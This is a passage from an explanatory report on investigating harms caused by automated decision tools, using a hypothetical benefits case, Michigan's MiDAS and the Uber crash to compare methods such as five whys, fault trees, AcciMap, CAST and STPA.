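The excess fraction among the 55 is 25/55, or about 45%. On these figures alone, and if the tool never prevented a wrong stop, that is also the chance that any one claimant would have kept the benefit without it. The balance of probabilities requires more than 50%, so all 55 could lose in court although the tool harmed 25 of them. If the total were 61, the chance would be just over 50%, and all 61 might win, including 30 whom the tool did not harm.

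The increase of 25 is a net figure, so the tool may have harmed more than 25 claimants if it also prevented some wrong stops. For example, if it saved 10 of the 30 claimants who would have wrongly lost their benefit under the old system and harmed 35 others, the increase would still be 25.

Burges Salmon mentions the Fairchild exception in English law, which deals with conduct that materially increases the risk of harm, as one way courts might handle difficulties in proving causation. Evidence about individuals can also help. A claimant whose score falls below the threshold after the office corrects a record has a stronger case than one based on the 45% alone, especially if caseworkers in a test leave the claim alone when it isn't flagged.

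The office does not need to identify the 25 to prevent further harm, since removing the cause protects people like them. But aggregate harm is difficult to record as an incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that harm spread over thousands of people, and potentially unobservable in any one of them, may be among the most pressing and most difficult kinds to identify. One of their examples is YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed.

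### Michigan's MiDAS

Real cases may lack a before-and-after comparison. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and assess penalties. A partial review of 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made by itself concluded that 93% were wrong, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the state's final figures and covers 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed.

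| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the two groups were alike to begin with, the excess-fraction formula implies that leaving out the investigator explains (0.85 − 0.44)/0.85, or about 48%, of the reversals in the computer-only group. But nothing suggests that the agency chose the referred cases at random, and they may have had stronger evidence of fraud.

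The reversal rates are also not quite error rates. The agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might have owed that money back even without MiDAS, so the harm from the false fraud finding is mainly the penalty and the accusation.

The agency had also given reasons for 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. Averaging spreads those wages to $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. The US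 Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers were slow to do this, so some reversals may reflect missing evidence more than proven innocence.

Like the error in Ms A's record, this one spread money over time in a way that never happened. The choice of element matters in a replay because the wages in the file may have been correct, and an investigator who checked only the input would have missed a faulty rule for processing it. A staff member applying the same rule by hand could have reached the same false finding.

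Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a further cause, a major data-import fault that meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Fixing either this fault or the averaging rule would leave the other in place, and the state's figures do not separate their effects. The figures also don't include the rate of false findings before MiDAS, so nobody can use them to calculate how many the program added.

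The agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases by itself in August 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The class had only about 3,000 members (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). A 2019 state supreme court decision had reduced the number of people eligible for payment (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

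Replacing the technology took even longer. In 2023, the agency signed a contract for a system to replace MiDAS and the related claims platform, MiWAM, as it announced in *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*. CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* reports the launch of MiWAM's successor, MiUI, whose benefit functions the agency had scheduled for 9 November 2026.

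### Labelling causes as known or potential

Outsiders usually have less information than Michigan published. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a way to record probable causes from public reports without presenting guesses as facts. Its Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, hosted by the AI Incident Database, classifies the system's purpose, how it was built and which technical failures may have led to the harm.

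Annotators begin with the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, because it is nearly always clear from press reports. They then infer the likely method from expert knowledge and from the technology used in earlier incidents with the same goal. From incidents with similar goals and methods, they identify likely failures, such as "distributional bias". Annotators link each label to a passage in the reports, explain their reasoning and mark the label "known" if they are nearly certain or "potential" if they only consider it more likely than average.

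In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of labels were "known" and 51.32% were "potential". The share of known causes was probably lower, because these percentages also count labels for goals. If every goal was known, only about 39% of the labels for methods and failures were known.

In this procedure, annotators use earlier classifications to interpret new incidents, so a mistaken guess about one translation system can make the same guess seem more plausible for the next. The "potential" label guards against this only if later users keep it. Anyone who counts "potential" labels together with the rest would treat some of the annotators' expectations as findings.

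The taxonomy has also been applied to only some of the database's incidents. Paeth and colleagues reported that 188 of more than 750 had classifications under it, and Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that nobody had applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of its incidents. The taxonomy covers only technical failures, so it would not include the four-minute review or the rule that stops payment before an appeal.

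Within those limits, the labels suit an investigator's own notes. In Ms A's file, the wrong income entry is a "known" cause of the score, because the replay tested it directly. The missing plausibility check is "potential" until someone reads the code. For MiDAS, the state's breakdown justifies marking wage averaging as "known" in the staff-involved cases it covers. An outsider with only the newspaper's account of the import fault should mark that fault "potential".

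## Tracing causes with five whys, fishbone diagrams and fault trees

The investigators of Ms A's case now have a list of contributing factors, including a wrong income entry, a hidden note, four-minute reviews and a rule on appeals. They still have to work out how these connect and which the office should change. Five whys follows one chain of causes back from the harm. A fishbone diagram sorts possible causes by type, and a fault tree shows which combinations of failures are enough to produce the harm.

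### Five whys

In the five whys method, investigators state the problem, ask why it happened, and then ask why about each answer. They treat the last answer, usually about the fifth, as the root cause. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, traces the method to Toyota's production system and notes that the World Health Organization and the English National Health Service both promote it, although its popularity is not based on evidence that it works.

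Lean Blog's *The 5 Whys Only Work When They’re Sequential, Not Scattershot* (2009) warns that many users of the five whys method ask five loosely related questions, when each "why" should build directly on the previous answer.

Both chains below follow that rule, and both teams have the same file. Suppose interviews have added two facts to it. The income form has no field for one-off payments because the office designed it for people with steady wages. Managers left the notes system off the review screen because they expected a second caseworker to catch mistakes.

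| Question | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the office stop Ms A's payments? | The tool flagged her claim | Two caseworkers confirmed a flag |
| Why? | Her income looked far higher than she had declared | Nothing on their screen contradicted it |
| Why? | The record showed her yearly bonus as monthly pay | The colleague's note was in an unlinked system |
| Why? | The income form has no field for one-off payments | Managers left that system off the screen |
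| Why? | The office designed the form for people with steady wages | They expected a second caseworker to catch mistakes |

Every answer is true, yet the first team would redesign the form and the second would change what reviewers see. The teams diverged at the first question because both a flag and two confirmations led to the stop, and the method gives no basis for choosing which to pursue. Neither chain reaches the rule that stops payment before an appeal. A third team that started with "Why did Ms A lose her flat?" would probably have found that rule immediately.

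The teams also chose where to stop. The first team could have stopped at the third answer and corrected one record, or gone on to ask why nobody had reviewed the form. *Learning from safety science* (2023), a paper on cybersecurity incidents, similarly argues that in any investigation, a search for a technical root cause will probably end in a technical fix, while a sociologist might blame the same incident on the organisation's culture.

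Card's example is a hospital patient who received medication meant for someone else. One chain of whys leads from an unchecked wristband through a broken wristband printer and a label jam to poor product design. Another starts with two patients with similar names in one room and leads through a norovirus outbreak among the nurses to a culture of "just get the job done". A full diagram has 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so Card calculates that five whys would find less than 3% of the opportunities for improvement. That figure probably overstates how much the method misses, since many of the 75 would not be worth acting on, but the two chains still lead to very different fixes.

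Card also rejects the assumption that the last "why" is the best place to intervene. A barcode reader that blocks medication until someone has checked the patient's identity is more likely than a better printer to prevent another such error. The benefits office could block confirmation on its screen until the caseworker has opened the notes. That change would act close to the harm in the chain of causes, and it could catch wrong records unrelated to the income form.

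Defenders of five whys reply that it is only one part of a fuller process, and that users need not stop at five. But asking more questions extends a single chain of causes and doesn't uncover parallel ones. Card would keep the method for teaching but abandon it for investigations, especially in patient safety. Abandoning it seems right when investigating any harm that got past several safeguards. For a minor fault with a short history, such as a data import that failed overnight, five whys is quick and probably good enough.

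### Fishbone diagrams

A fishbone diagram, also called an Ishikawa diagram, gives investigators the breadth that a single chain lacks. They write the harm at the head of the fish and draw a rib for each type of cause. They then take the ribs one at a time, ask the people who do the work what could have contributed, and add earlier causes as smaller bones. The product is a one-page map of candidates, which for Ms A might look like this:

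| Rib | Candidate causes |
|---|---|
| Data | Bonus entered as monthly pay; no field for one-off payments |
| Software | No check for a sudden rise in pay; threshold of 0.80; notes missing from the review screen |
| Procedure | Second caseworker uses the same screen; payment stops before an appeal |
| People | Both caseworkers confirmed the flag; caseworkers never learn the consequences of their mistakes |
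| Management | Four minutes per review; reliance on a second reviewer |

A fishbone diagram has room for both teams' findings and for the appeal rule they missed. Card includes fishbones among the "more systems-focused" techniques he would use instead of five whys. They suit the early part of an inquiry, when people from several departments each have a favourite explanation. The entries are only candidate causes, so investigators should label them "known" or "potential" as the evidence allows.

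The diagram doesn't show how the factors combine. The confirmations are on one rib and the missing notes on another, so a reader could take them for separate causes and miss that the hidden note may have been enough to make both reviews fail. The diagram also doesn't show whether the office has to fix all eleven items or whether fixing one would be enough.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works down through the combinations of faults that could produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls that book the leading technical source on it.

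The first step in building a fault tree is to choose a top event that is neither too general nor too specific. "The office harms claimants" is so general that the analysis would become unmanageable, while an analysis of "the office stopped Ms A's payments" would reveal little about anyone else's claim. "The office stops an honest claimant's payment" lies between the two.

Investigators then connect each event to the events immediately below it through a gate. An AND gate means the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. They continue down until they reach events that they can check against evidence and that someone could change.

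Vesely and colleagues distinguish faults from failures. If a drawbridge opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the wrong command, the bridge has not failed, but its opening is still a fault. Much like the bridge, the benefits tool did not fail, because it scored the income figure it received. Investigators can therefore extend the fault tree past the flag to the record that triggered it.

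A simple tree for wrong stops that begin with a bad record needs four basic events:

- R: the income record is wrong in a way that triggers a flag.
- A: the first caseworker confirms the flag despite having the note on screen.
- B: the second caseworker does the same.
- S: the shared screen hides the note from both, and nothing else on it reveals the mistake.

The tree then looks like this:

- The office stops an honest claimant's payment (AND)
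  - R
  - The first caseworker confirms the flag (OR)
    - A
    - S
  - The second caseworker confirms the flag (OR)
    - B
    - S

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to produce the top event. "Smallest" means that if any one failure in the set had not happened, the rest of that set would not have been enough. To find the sets, investigators write the tree as an equation in which T is the top event, a dot means "and" and a plus sign means "or":

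T = R · (A + S) · (B + S)

T = R · (A·B + A·S + S·B + S·S)

Two rules simplify this. S·S is just S, because a screen that hides the note from both caseworkers is one event, however often it appears in the tree. A·S and S·B also drop out, because S is already enough by itself to get a flag past both reviews. That leaves:

T = R · (A·B + S) = R·A·B + R·S

The minimal cut sets are {R, A, B} and {R, S}. The first describes the protection managers thought they had, in which a bad record does harm only if two people separately overlook the note. In the second, a bad record and one badly designed screen are enough. S replaces both A and B, so the two reviews amount to a single safeguard when the note is hidden.

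Vesely and colleagues give a physical example with the same structure. Two pumps send water to a reactor through one valve, and the flow stops if both pumps fail or if the valve closes. Having a second pump doesn't help when the valve is closed, just as a second caseworker doesn't help when the note is hidden.

They recommend listing the shortest sets first because a combination of fewer failures is usually more likely, though they call this only a general indication. Investigators can also reverse the equation to find what would prevent the harm. The payment continues if the record is right, or if the screen shows the note and at least one caseworker acts on it. Linking the notes to the screen would therefore remove {R, S} but leave {R, A, B}. If caseworkers with four minutes tend to skip the notes, the office might gain little from the change. The test with caseworkers described earlier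 could measure this.

A fault tree shows what can go wrong, but investigators still have to establish what did. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) connects the two questions by applying Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal theory of what counts as the actual cause of an event to fault trees. In Ms A's case, the edit history and the replay establish R, and the caseworkers' screen establishes S if nothing else on it revealed the mistake. A and B did not happen, because the note was never on the screen. Her case therefore fits {R, S}.

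The algebra finds a shared dependence only if somebody has put it in the tree. An investigator who drew the two caseworkers as separate failures, without S, would get only {R, A, B}. To help find shared dependences, Vesely and colleagues suggest labelling each failure with things it might share with others, such as location, manufacturer or maintenance, then looking for a cause that could trigger every failure in a set. For an office, useful labels would include data source, screen, training and time limit. But their search would miss the four-minute limit, which could affect A and B but not R, so it would be sensible to look for causes shared by any two failures in a set.

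A tree also covers only the faults that its analysts find credible. This one leaves out wrong stops that don't involve a bad record. If a returned letter also stops payment, as in the earlier example, a wrong address is enough by itself to cause a wrong stop, and the tree needs a third set with one member. Each event in a tree either happens or doesn't, so a gate can't easily represent a rushed review that catches some errors and misses others.

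Fault trees are expensive and slow to build. They suit serious harms in procedures with several safeguards, where it matters whether those safeguards are independent.

### Language models as analysts

Because all this takes time, several people have tried using language models for part of it. Mylius (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, demonstrated an early version in which language models read incident reports and inferred potential causes. It was a four-week project for a course on AI alignment, and it aimed to collect causes from many past incidents to see which risks deserved priority.

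Other trials focus on specific industries. Wang, Najad-Davarani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Assessment in Radiation Oncology via LLM-Powered Root Cause Analysis*, used a language model to analyse 254 safety incidents. Jin, Bei and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures*, combined AI agents with five whys to examine IT incidents in banking. An agent using five whys presumably has the same trouble as a person with following a single chain of causes.

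Later tests of Mylius's approach checked how well it rates the severity of harm, which is easier than finding root causes. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sorts the AI Incident Database's reports into risk categories and rates the severity of each harm. Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents.

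MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on 10 incidents. On questions about cause, every model matched the experts' joint answer more often, by a clear margin, than the experts had initially matched each other. This is weak evidence that models can trace root causes because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, the causal taxonomy covers only which entity was responsible, whether it acted intentionally, and when. For Ms A, a model could answer "AI, unintentional, after deployment" without identifying the income record or the hidden note.

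Ten incidents is also a very small sample, and the experts often disagreed. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict when assigning risk levels under the EU AI Act. Opus 4.6 reached the human level after MIT clarified its instructions, but it was tested on the same 10 incidents that led to the clarifications. MIT plans to hold back some incidents for future checks.

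Building a fault tree is harder than sorting reports, because the model has to get the gates right. The University of York describes errors in a fault-tree assistant based on GPT-4, which sometimes ignored its instructions on how to handle redundancy. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. A wrong OR gate makes a system look more fragile than it is, while a wrong AND gate can suggest a safeguard that does not exist, which would hide {R, S}.

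*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) proposes a more modest role, in which the human analyst builds the tree and the model only suggests further causes. This seems the better division of work for now. If the model suggests checking whether both caseworkers used the same screen, investigators can do so, and they lose only a few minutes if the suggestion is bad.

### The search for "the" root cause

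The main criticism of root-cause analysis comes from health care, which borrowed it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) argues that the problem starts with the name, which implies that a harm has one root cause or very few. Investigations then too often produce a simple linear story when several causes interacted. The paper says that both timelines and five whys encourage this, so Ms A's investigators should not treat their table of dates as an explanation.

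Their main example is a hospital where a patient having cataract surgery received the wrong lens. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought by an assistant and one by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon individually responsible for selecting the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

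The first investigation named two causes, so a belief in one root cause can't be the whole explanation. It seems to have stopped too early, establishing that a check had failed but not why. Peerally and colleagues describe other pressures with the same effect, including tight deadlines, local teams with little training, and a tendency to end the analysis at a cause that suits everyone involved. They also point out that some causes lie with equipment suppliers, whom a hospital cannot control.

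Even so, they defend root-cause analysis as a promising approach that health care has applied badly, and note that it covers a range of techniques. They want trained investigators, a recognised role for patients and relatives, and analysis of many incidents together. Card also accepts that investigators can learn important lessons from root-cause analysis, but doubts that current practice does much to improve outcomes. This defence is convincing for methods that can identify several causes, such as fault trees, but less so for five whys, where even a skilled team ends up with a single causal chain.

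The benefits office could analyse its incidents together by sorting each month's 55 wrong stops by the cut set they fit. If most fit {R, S}, the screen is the priority. If many fit {R, A, B}, caseworkers are overlooking information they already have, and the office needs to look at the four-minute limit. Cases that fit neither set would show investigators what they had left out of the tree.

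## Tracing causes through the organisation with HFACS, AcciMap and CAST

The fault tree shows that a wrong income record and a screen without notes are enough to stop an honest claimant's payment. It doesn't explain why the office built the screen that way, or why nobody acted when wrong stops rose from 30 to 55 a month. To answer those questions, investigators need methods that also cover managers, the provider and government.

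Suppose further interviews have added four facts to Ms A's file:

- The ministry that funds the office paid for the tool on condition that the office cut its caseworkers by a fifth.
- Team leaders count the claims each caseworker closes, and ask for an explanation when someone rejects a flag.
- The provider measures the tool's accuracy as the share of flags that caseworkers confirm.
- A separate appeals team corrects wrong stops. It gives managers a monthly total but tells the caseworkers and the provider nothing.

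### The Swiss cheese model and HFACS

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with harm getting through when the holes in the slices line up. For Ms A, the slices are the record-keeping, the tool's threshold, the two caseworkers and the appeal. The picture is a useful reminder that several things had to go wrong, but it can also suggest that the holes lined up by bad luck, whereas the hidden note put the same hole in both caseworkers' slices.

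The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns this picture into categories at four levels. It comes from aviation, and Ezell and colleagues cite it as a model for AI incident reporting. Investigators usually start with the act closest to the harm and work upwards.

| HFACS level | Ms A's case |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Both caseworkers confirmed a wrong flag |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The screen hid the note, and each review lasted about four minutes |
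| Unsafe supervision | Team leaders counted closed claims and questioned rejected flags |
| Organisational influences | Managers relied on a second caseworker, and the income form assumed steady wages |

The right remedy depends on the type of unsafe act. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, describes Reason's distinction between slips (failures of attention), lapses (failures of memory) and mistakes, in which people do what they intended but the plan was wrong. The caseworkers meant to confirm the flag, so they made a mistake. A reminder to concentrate might prevent slips, but it would not have given them the missing fact.

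Fixed categories make HFACS useful for comparing many cases. But its highest level is the organisation itself, so the ministry's condition and the provider's way of measuring accuracy don't fit anywhere in the table, although both may have contributed. The table also doesn't show how the levels connect, for example whether the team leaders' counting led to the short reviews.

### AcciMap

AcciMap, which the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, covers more of the system and shows how causes are connected. Investigators first draw an "actor map" of everyone who shares responsibility for safety, from government down to the people doing the work, along with the equipment they use. They then write down what each actor did or failed to do and draw arrows from each contribution to the ones it influenced.

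Stanton and colleagues used it on the Uber test-car crash that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, working from the preliminary official report and press coverage. Their map has 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. At the top, no national or international standards existed for testing such cars, so Uber had no technical guidance. Lower down, Uber's engineers had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking because false detections could make the ride erratic. The driver worked alone on eight-hour shifts and had to watch the road, judge the car's performance and make notes on a tablet.

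The analysis led to 21 potential recommendations, including new testing standards, a second driver and working emergency brakes. But Stanton and colleagues also say that the pedestrian should have used the designated crossing and avoided drugs, which shows that analysts can map the whole system and still give individuals advice that nobody can enforce.

AcciMap originally had six levels, and the Uber analysis added national committees and international influences. Six are enough for Ms A:

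| AcciMap level | Ms A's case |
|---|---|
| Government policy and budgets | The ministry made its funding conditional on staff cuts |
| Regulators and associations | No outside body asked how many honest claimants lost payments |
| Management of the office and the provider | Managers relied on a second caseworker; the provider counted confirmed flags as correct |
| Technical and operational management | Team leaders rewarded speed; designers left notes off the screen |
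| The work itself | A colleague wrote a note that the caseworkers could not see; both confirmed the flag |
| Equipment and surroundings | The record showed a yearly bonus as monthly pay; the tool scored it at 0.91 |

One chain of arrows would run from the ministry's condition to fewer caseworkers, then to four-minute reviews and the two confirmations. Investigators would need evidence for each arrow. If reviews already took four minutes before the cuts, for example, the chain breaks, and the ministry's condition explains much less.

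The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts from ordinary work instead of failures. Investigators describe each function, such as recording pay or reviewing a flag, and how it varies from day to day. They then look for how normal variations can combine to cause harm. For example, a colleague who puts a note in the usual place and a caseworker whose queue is slightly longer than usual may both be within the normal range. FRAM is most useful when no single step looks wrong.

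### CAST: the loss, the hazard and the control structure

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) rests on an accident model called STAMP, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed and sets out in *Engineering a Safer World*. In this model, accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits, which can occur even if nothing breaks. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that a growing number of losses involve interactions between components that all work as intended. Ms A's case looks much like this, since the tool and the screen worked as designed and the caseworkers followed the procedure.

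Walsh and Schulker (2025), data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, demonstrate the five steps of CAST in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. Their example is a health system's algorithm for choosing patients for a special care programme. The algorithm automatically enrolled patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to doctors for evaluation. Its developers had trained it to predict future costs from old insurance claims, using cost as a substitute for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so their costs understate how ill they are. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

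The first step is to name the loss and the hazard and assemble the events. A loss is a harm or cost that the people concerned find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reverses the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is a condition the system must satisfy. In the health case, the loss was death or injury and the hazard was that the system did not enrol high-risk patients, so the constraint was that it must enrol them.

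For the benefits office, the loss is an eligible person's income or home. The hazard is that the office withholds payment from an eligible claimant, and the constraint is that it must not do so. A claimant with savings might have kept her flat after the same wrong stop, but the hazard would still have existed, so all 55 wrong stops a month violate the constraint.

A second useful constraint is that if the office withholds a payment by mistake, it must discover this and restart the payment before serious harm follows. The office had 83 days to notice its mistake between the caseworkers confirming the flag and Ms A losing her flat.

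The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom, with the instructions that go down and the information that comes back. The office's structure looks like this in words:

- The ministry gives managers money and a condition about staff numbers. It gets back figures on savings.
- Managers give caseworkers review rules and a time limit. They get back the number of claims closed, with a monthly total of wrong stops from the appeals team.
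- Managers give the provider a contract and approve the threshold. They get back the provider's accuracy figure.
- The provider configures and updates the tool. It gets back the caseworkers' decisions, which it treats as correct answers.
- The tool tells caseworkers which claims to review for fraud. It receives the income record but not the notes.
- Caseworkers order payments to continue or stop. They get back the income record and the score, but nothing about what happens to the claimant afterwards.
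- The appeals team can order payments to restart, but only after a claimant appeals.

The tool belongs in the structure because it controls the caseworkers' attention, even though it can't stop a payment by itself. The algorithm in the health example had more power because it could enrol patients without a doctor's decision.

### CAST: why each decision made sense

In the third step, investigators establish what each controller was responsible for, how it contributed to the loss and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. Listing what people should have done explains very little, since they presumably didn't mean to do the wrong thing.

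An instruction can be unsafe in four ways, and all four may have occurred in Ms A's case. Someone can fail to give a necessary instruction, as when managers did not require caseworkers to read the notes. Someone can give a harmful one, such as the order to stop her payments. An instruction can come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, as when her payments stopped before an appeal. It can also stay in force too long, as the order to stop her payments did.

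Investigators then look at each controller's "process model", which is its understanding of what it controls. The caseworkers believed the claimant had a large undeclared income, and the managers believed the office had two separate checks. Both beliefs were wrong but fitted the information each group had.

| Controller | Part in the loss | Why it made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Flagged an honest claimant | It had only the false income figure, so a high score followed from its design |
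| Caseworkers | Confirmed the flag | The record agreed with the score, a colleague would also check, and rejecting a flag meant explaining why |
| Managers | Left notes off the screen and allowed four minutes per claim | They believed the second review was a real safeguard, and they had fewer staff |
| Provider | Saw no need to change the tool | Caseworkers confirmed many flags, which made it look accurate |
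| Ministry | Tied the tool to staff cuts | It received figures on savings but none on harm to claimants |

Investigators have to fill most of the right-hand column from interviews, because logs seldom record why a decision seemed reasonable. It is also the easiest column to fill with labels instead of explanations. For example, Walsh and Schulker explain the doctors' part in the health case by saying that the doctors trusted the model and had similar biases. An investigator would still need to find out why the doctors trusted it. Walsh and Schulker give a more useful explanation of the developers' choice, which is that the developers had limited awareness of the medical and social context and no better measure of need.

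### CAST: flaws across the whole structure

The fourth step is to look at the whole structure for problems that no single controller could easily see. In the office, the most serious problem is probably in the feedback to the provider. When the caseworkers confirmed the flag on Ms A, the provider counted her as a correct detection. Her successful appeal would not change that figure, because the appeals team does not report to the provider. The more the caseworkers trust the tool, the more accurate it appears, which gives everyone more reason to trust it.

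Managers do receive a monthly total of wrong stops, so they could have seen the increase from 30 to 55. But the total doesn't show that irregular income or hidden notes caused the increase. Walsh and Schulker found a similar gap in the health case, where doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked information about how the model performed in use. They suggest tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients, a measure of need that doesn't depend on costs. The office needs an equally independent check, such as a detailed review of a random sample of stopped claims by staff who check original payslips.

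The two caseworkers also had a coordination problem. If each expected the other to catch mistakes, both might have checked less carefully than someone working alone would. Investigators can test this by comparing review times before and after the office added the second caseworker, if those records survive.

Culture matters too. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* describes assessments at the Texas City oil refinery, which all found that staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems upwards. The benefits office may have done the same on a smaller scale by requiring an explanation only from caseworkers who rejected flags, so that confirming a flag was always easier.

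Finally, investigators should ask how the structure changed over time. A two-person review may have worked well when the office had more staff and caseworkers knew the claimants. Staff cuts and growing confidence in the tool could then have gradually weakened it without anyone deciding to make it unsafe.

### CAST: the improvement programme

The fifth step is to recommend ways to fix these flaws. Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations for the health algorithm. Medical experts and diverse panels should help design and review it, and developers should train it to predict a better measure of health, such as chronic conditions. The health system should publish anonymised results and explore other ways of dividing the work between the model and the doctors. For example, the model could audit doctors' decisions instead of making its own. Walsh and Schulker warn that giving doctors more authority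 would help only if the doctors don't share the model's bias.

The same warning applies to the benefits office. If it gave caseworkers more authority but left them with the same income record, they would probably make the same mistake. A first draft of its programme might therefore look like this:

| Flaw | Change | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers see only the record that triggered the flag | Show the notes and require a look at original pay documents before a stop | Managers |
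| The provider treats confirmed flags as correct | Send it the results of appeals and sampled reviews | Managers, appeals team and provider |
| Rejecting a flag takes more explanation than confirming one | Require a short reason for both | Team leaders |
| The ministry sees savings but not harm | Report wrong stops alongside savings | Managers and ministry |
| The stop takes effect before anyone hears the claimant | Contact the claimant first, except in urgent cases | Managers |

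The programme assigns actions to every controller except the software. This is typical of the method, but it creates a practical problem, because the investigators may have been hired by managers who can change the screen but not the ministry's funding conditions. The investigators should still record the ministry's role, because otherwise the office may add a longer review that it doesn't have the staff to carry out.

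### Patterns in 100 AI incidents

Walsh and Schulker demonstrate the full five steps only on the health algorithm, but they also looked for recurring losses and hazards in 100 incidents. They started from the AI Incident Database and used a classification that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had applied to some entries. Hoffmann draws on the same annotations. Walsh and Schulker focused on incidents in which AI played a meaningful role and an identifiable person or thing suffered, or nearly suffered, tangible harm. They included both physical systems, such as vehicles, and software that only supports decisions.

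They identified seven types of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, followed by loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits.

| Loss | Where it mainly occurred | Common hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury; damage to property | Mobile AI systems, with some cases in medical decision support | Failure to keep a minimum distance |
| Loss of freedom; loss of income or benefits | Social, judicial and workplace decision support | Imposing a sanction or withholding a benefit |

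Ms A's case would fit the second row. Walsh and Schulker point out that none of these losses or hazards is specific to AI. The way the unsafe instruction arises, and how to prevent it, may be. A hazard list from an older paper-based process is therefore probably a good starting point for an investigator.

The ranking of losses is less informative, because the press notices a car crash much more easily than a stopped benefit. The selection also requires tangible harm or a near miss, so it leaves out people whom a system treated unfairly without causing an identifiable concrete loss.

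### STPA and frontier AI

Investigators use CAST to find the inadequate control behind an accident, while designers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find inadequate control in a design (Thomas, 2013, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*). Both methods involve losses, hazards and a control structure, so an organisation that did an STPA before launch would already have much of what a CAST investigator needs.

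Two papers from 2025 extend STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Mylius applied STPA to a published safety plan and concluded that it could find causes that AI companies' unstructured workshops and expert discussions might miss.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) developed prompts to help safety staff work out how people might lose control of a system containing AI. The prompts cover each part of a control loop, including the controller's rules, its process model, the process it controls, and the sensors that send information back. The paper demonstrates the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

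The prompts cover only a simple system in operation. Barrett and colleagues say they haven't fully addressed harder arrangements, such as multiple AI agents, systems that improve themselves and controllers that combine humans with AI. The last is a significant gap for AI-assisted decisions, because the tool and the caseworkers in Ms A's office together form such a controller. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether the framework could apply to AI more capable than people. For now, its prompts on process models and sensors seem most useful as a checklist for CAST interviews.

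### Comparing cost, agreement and coverage

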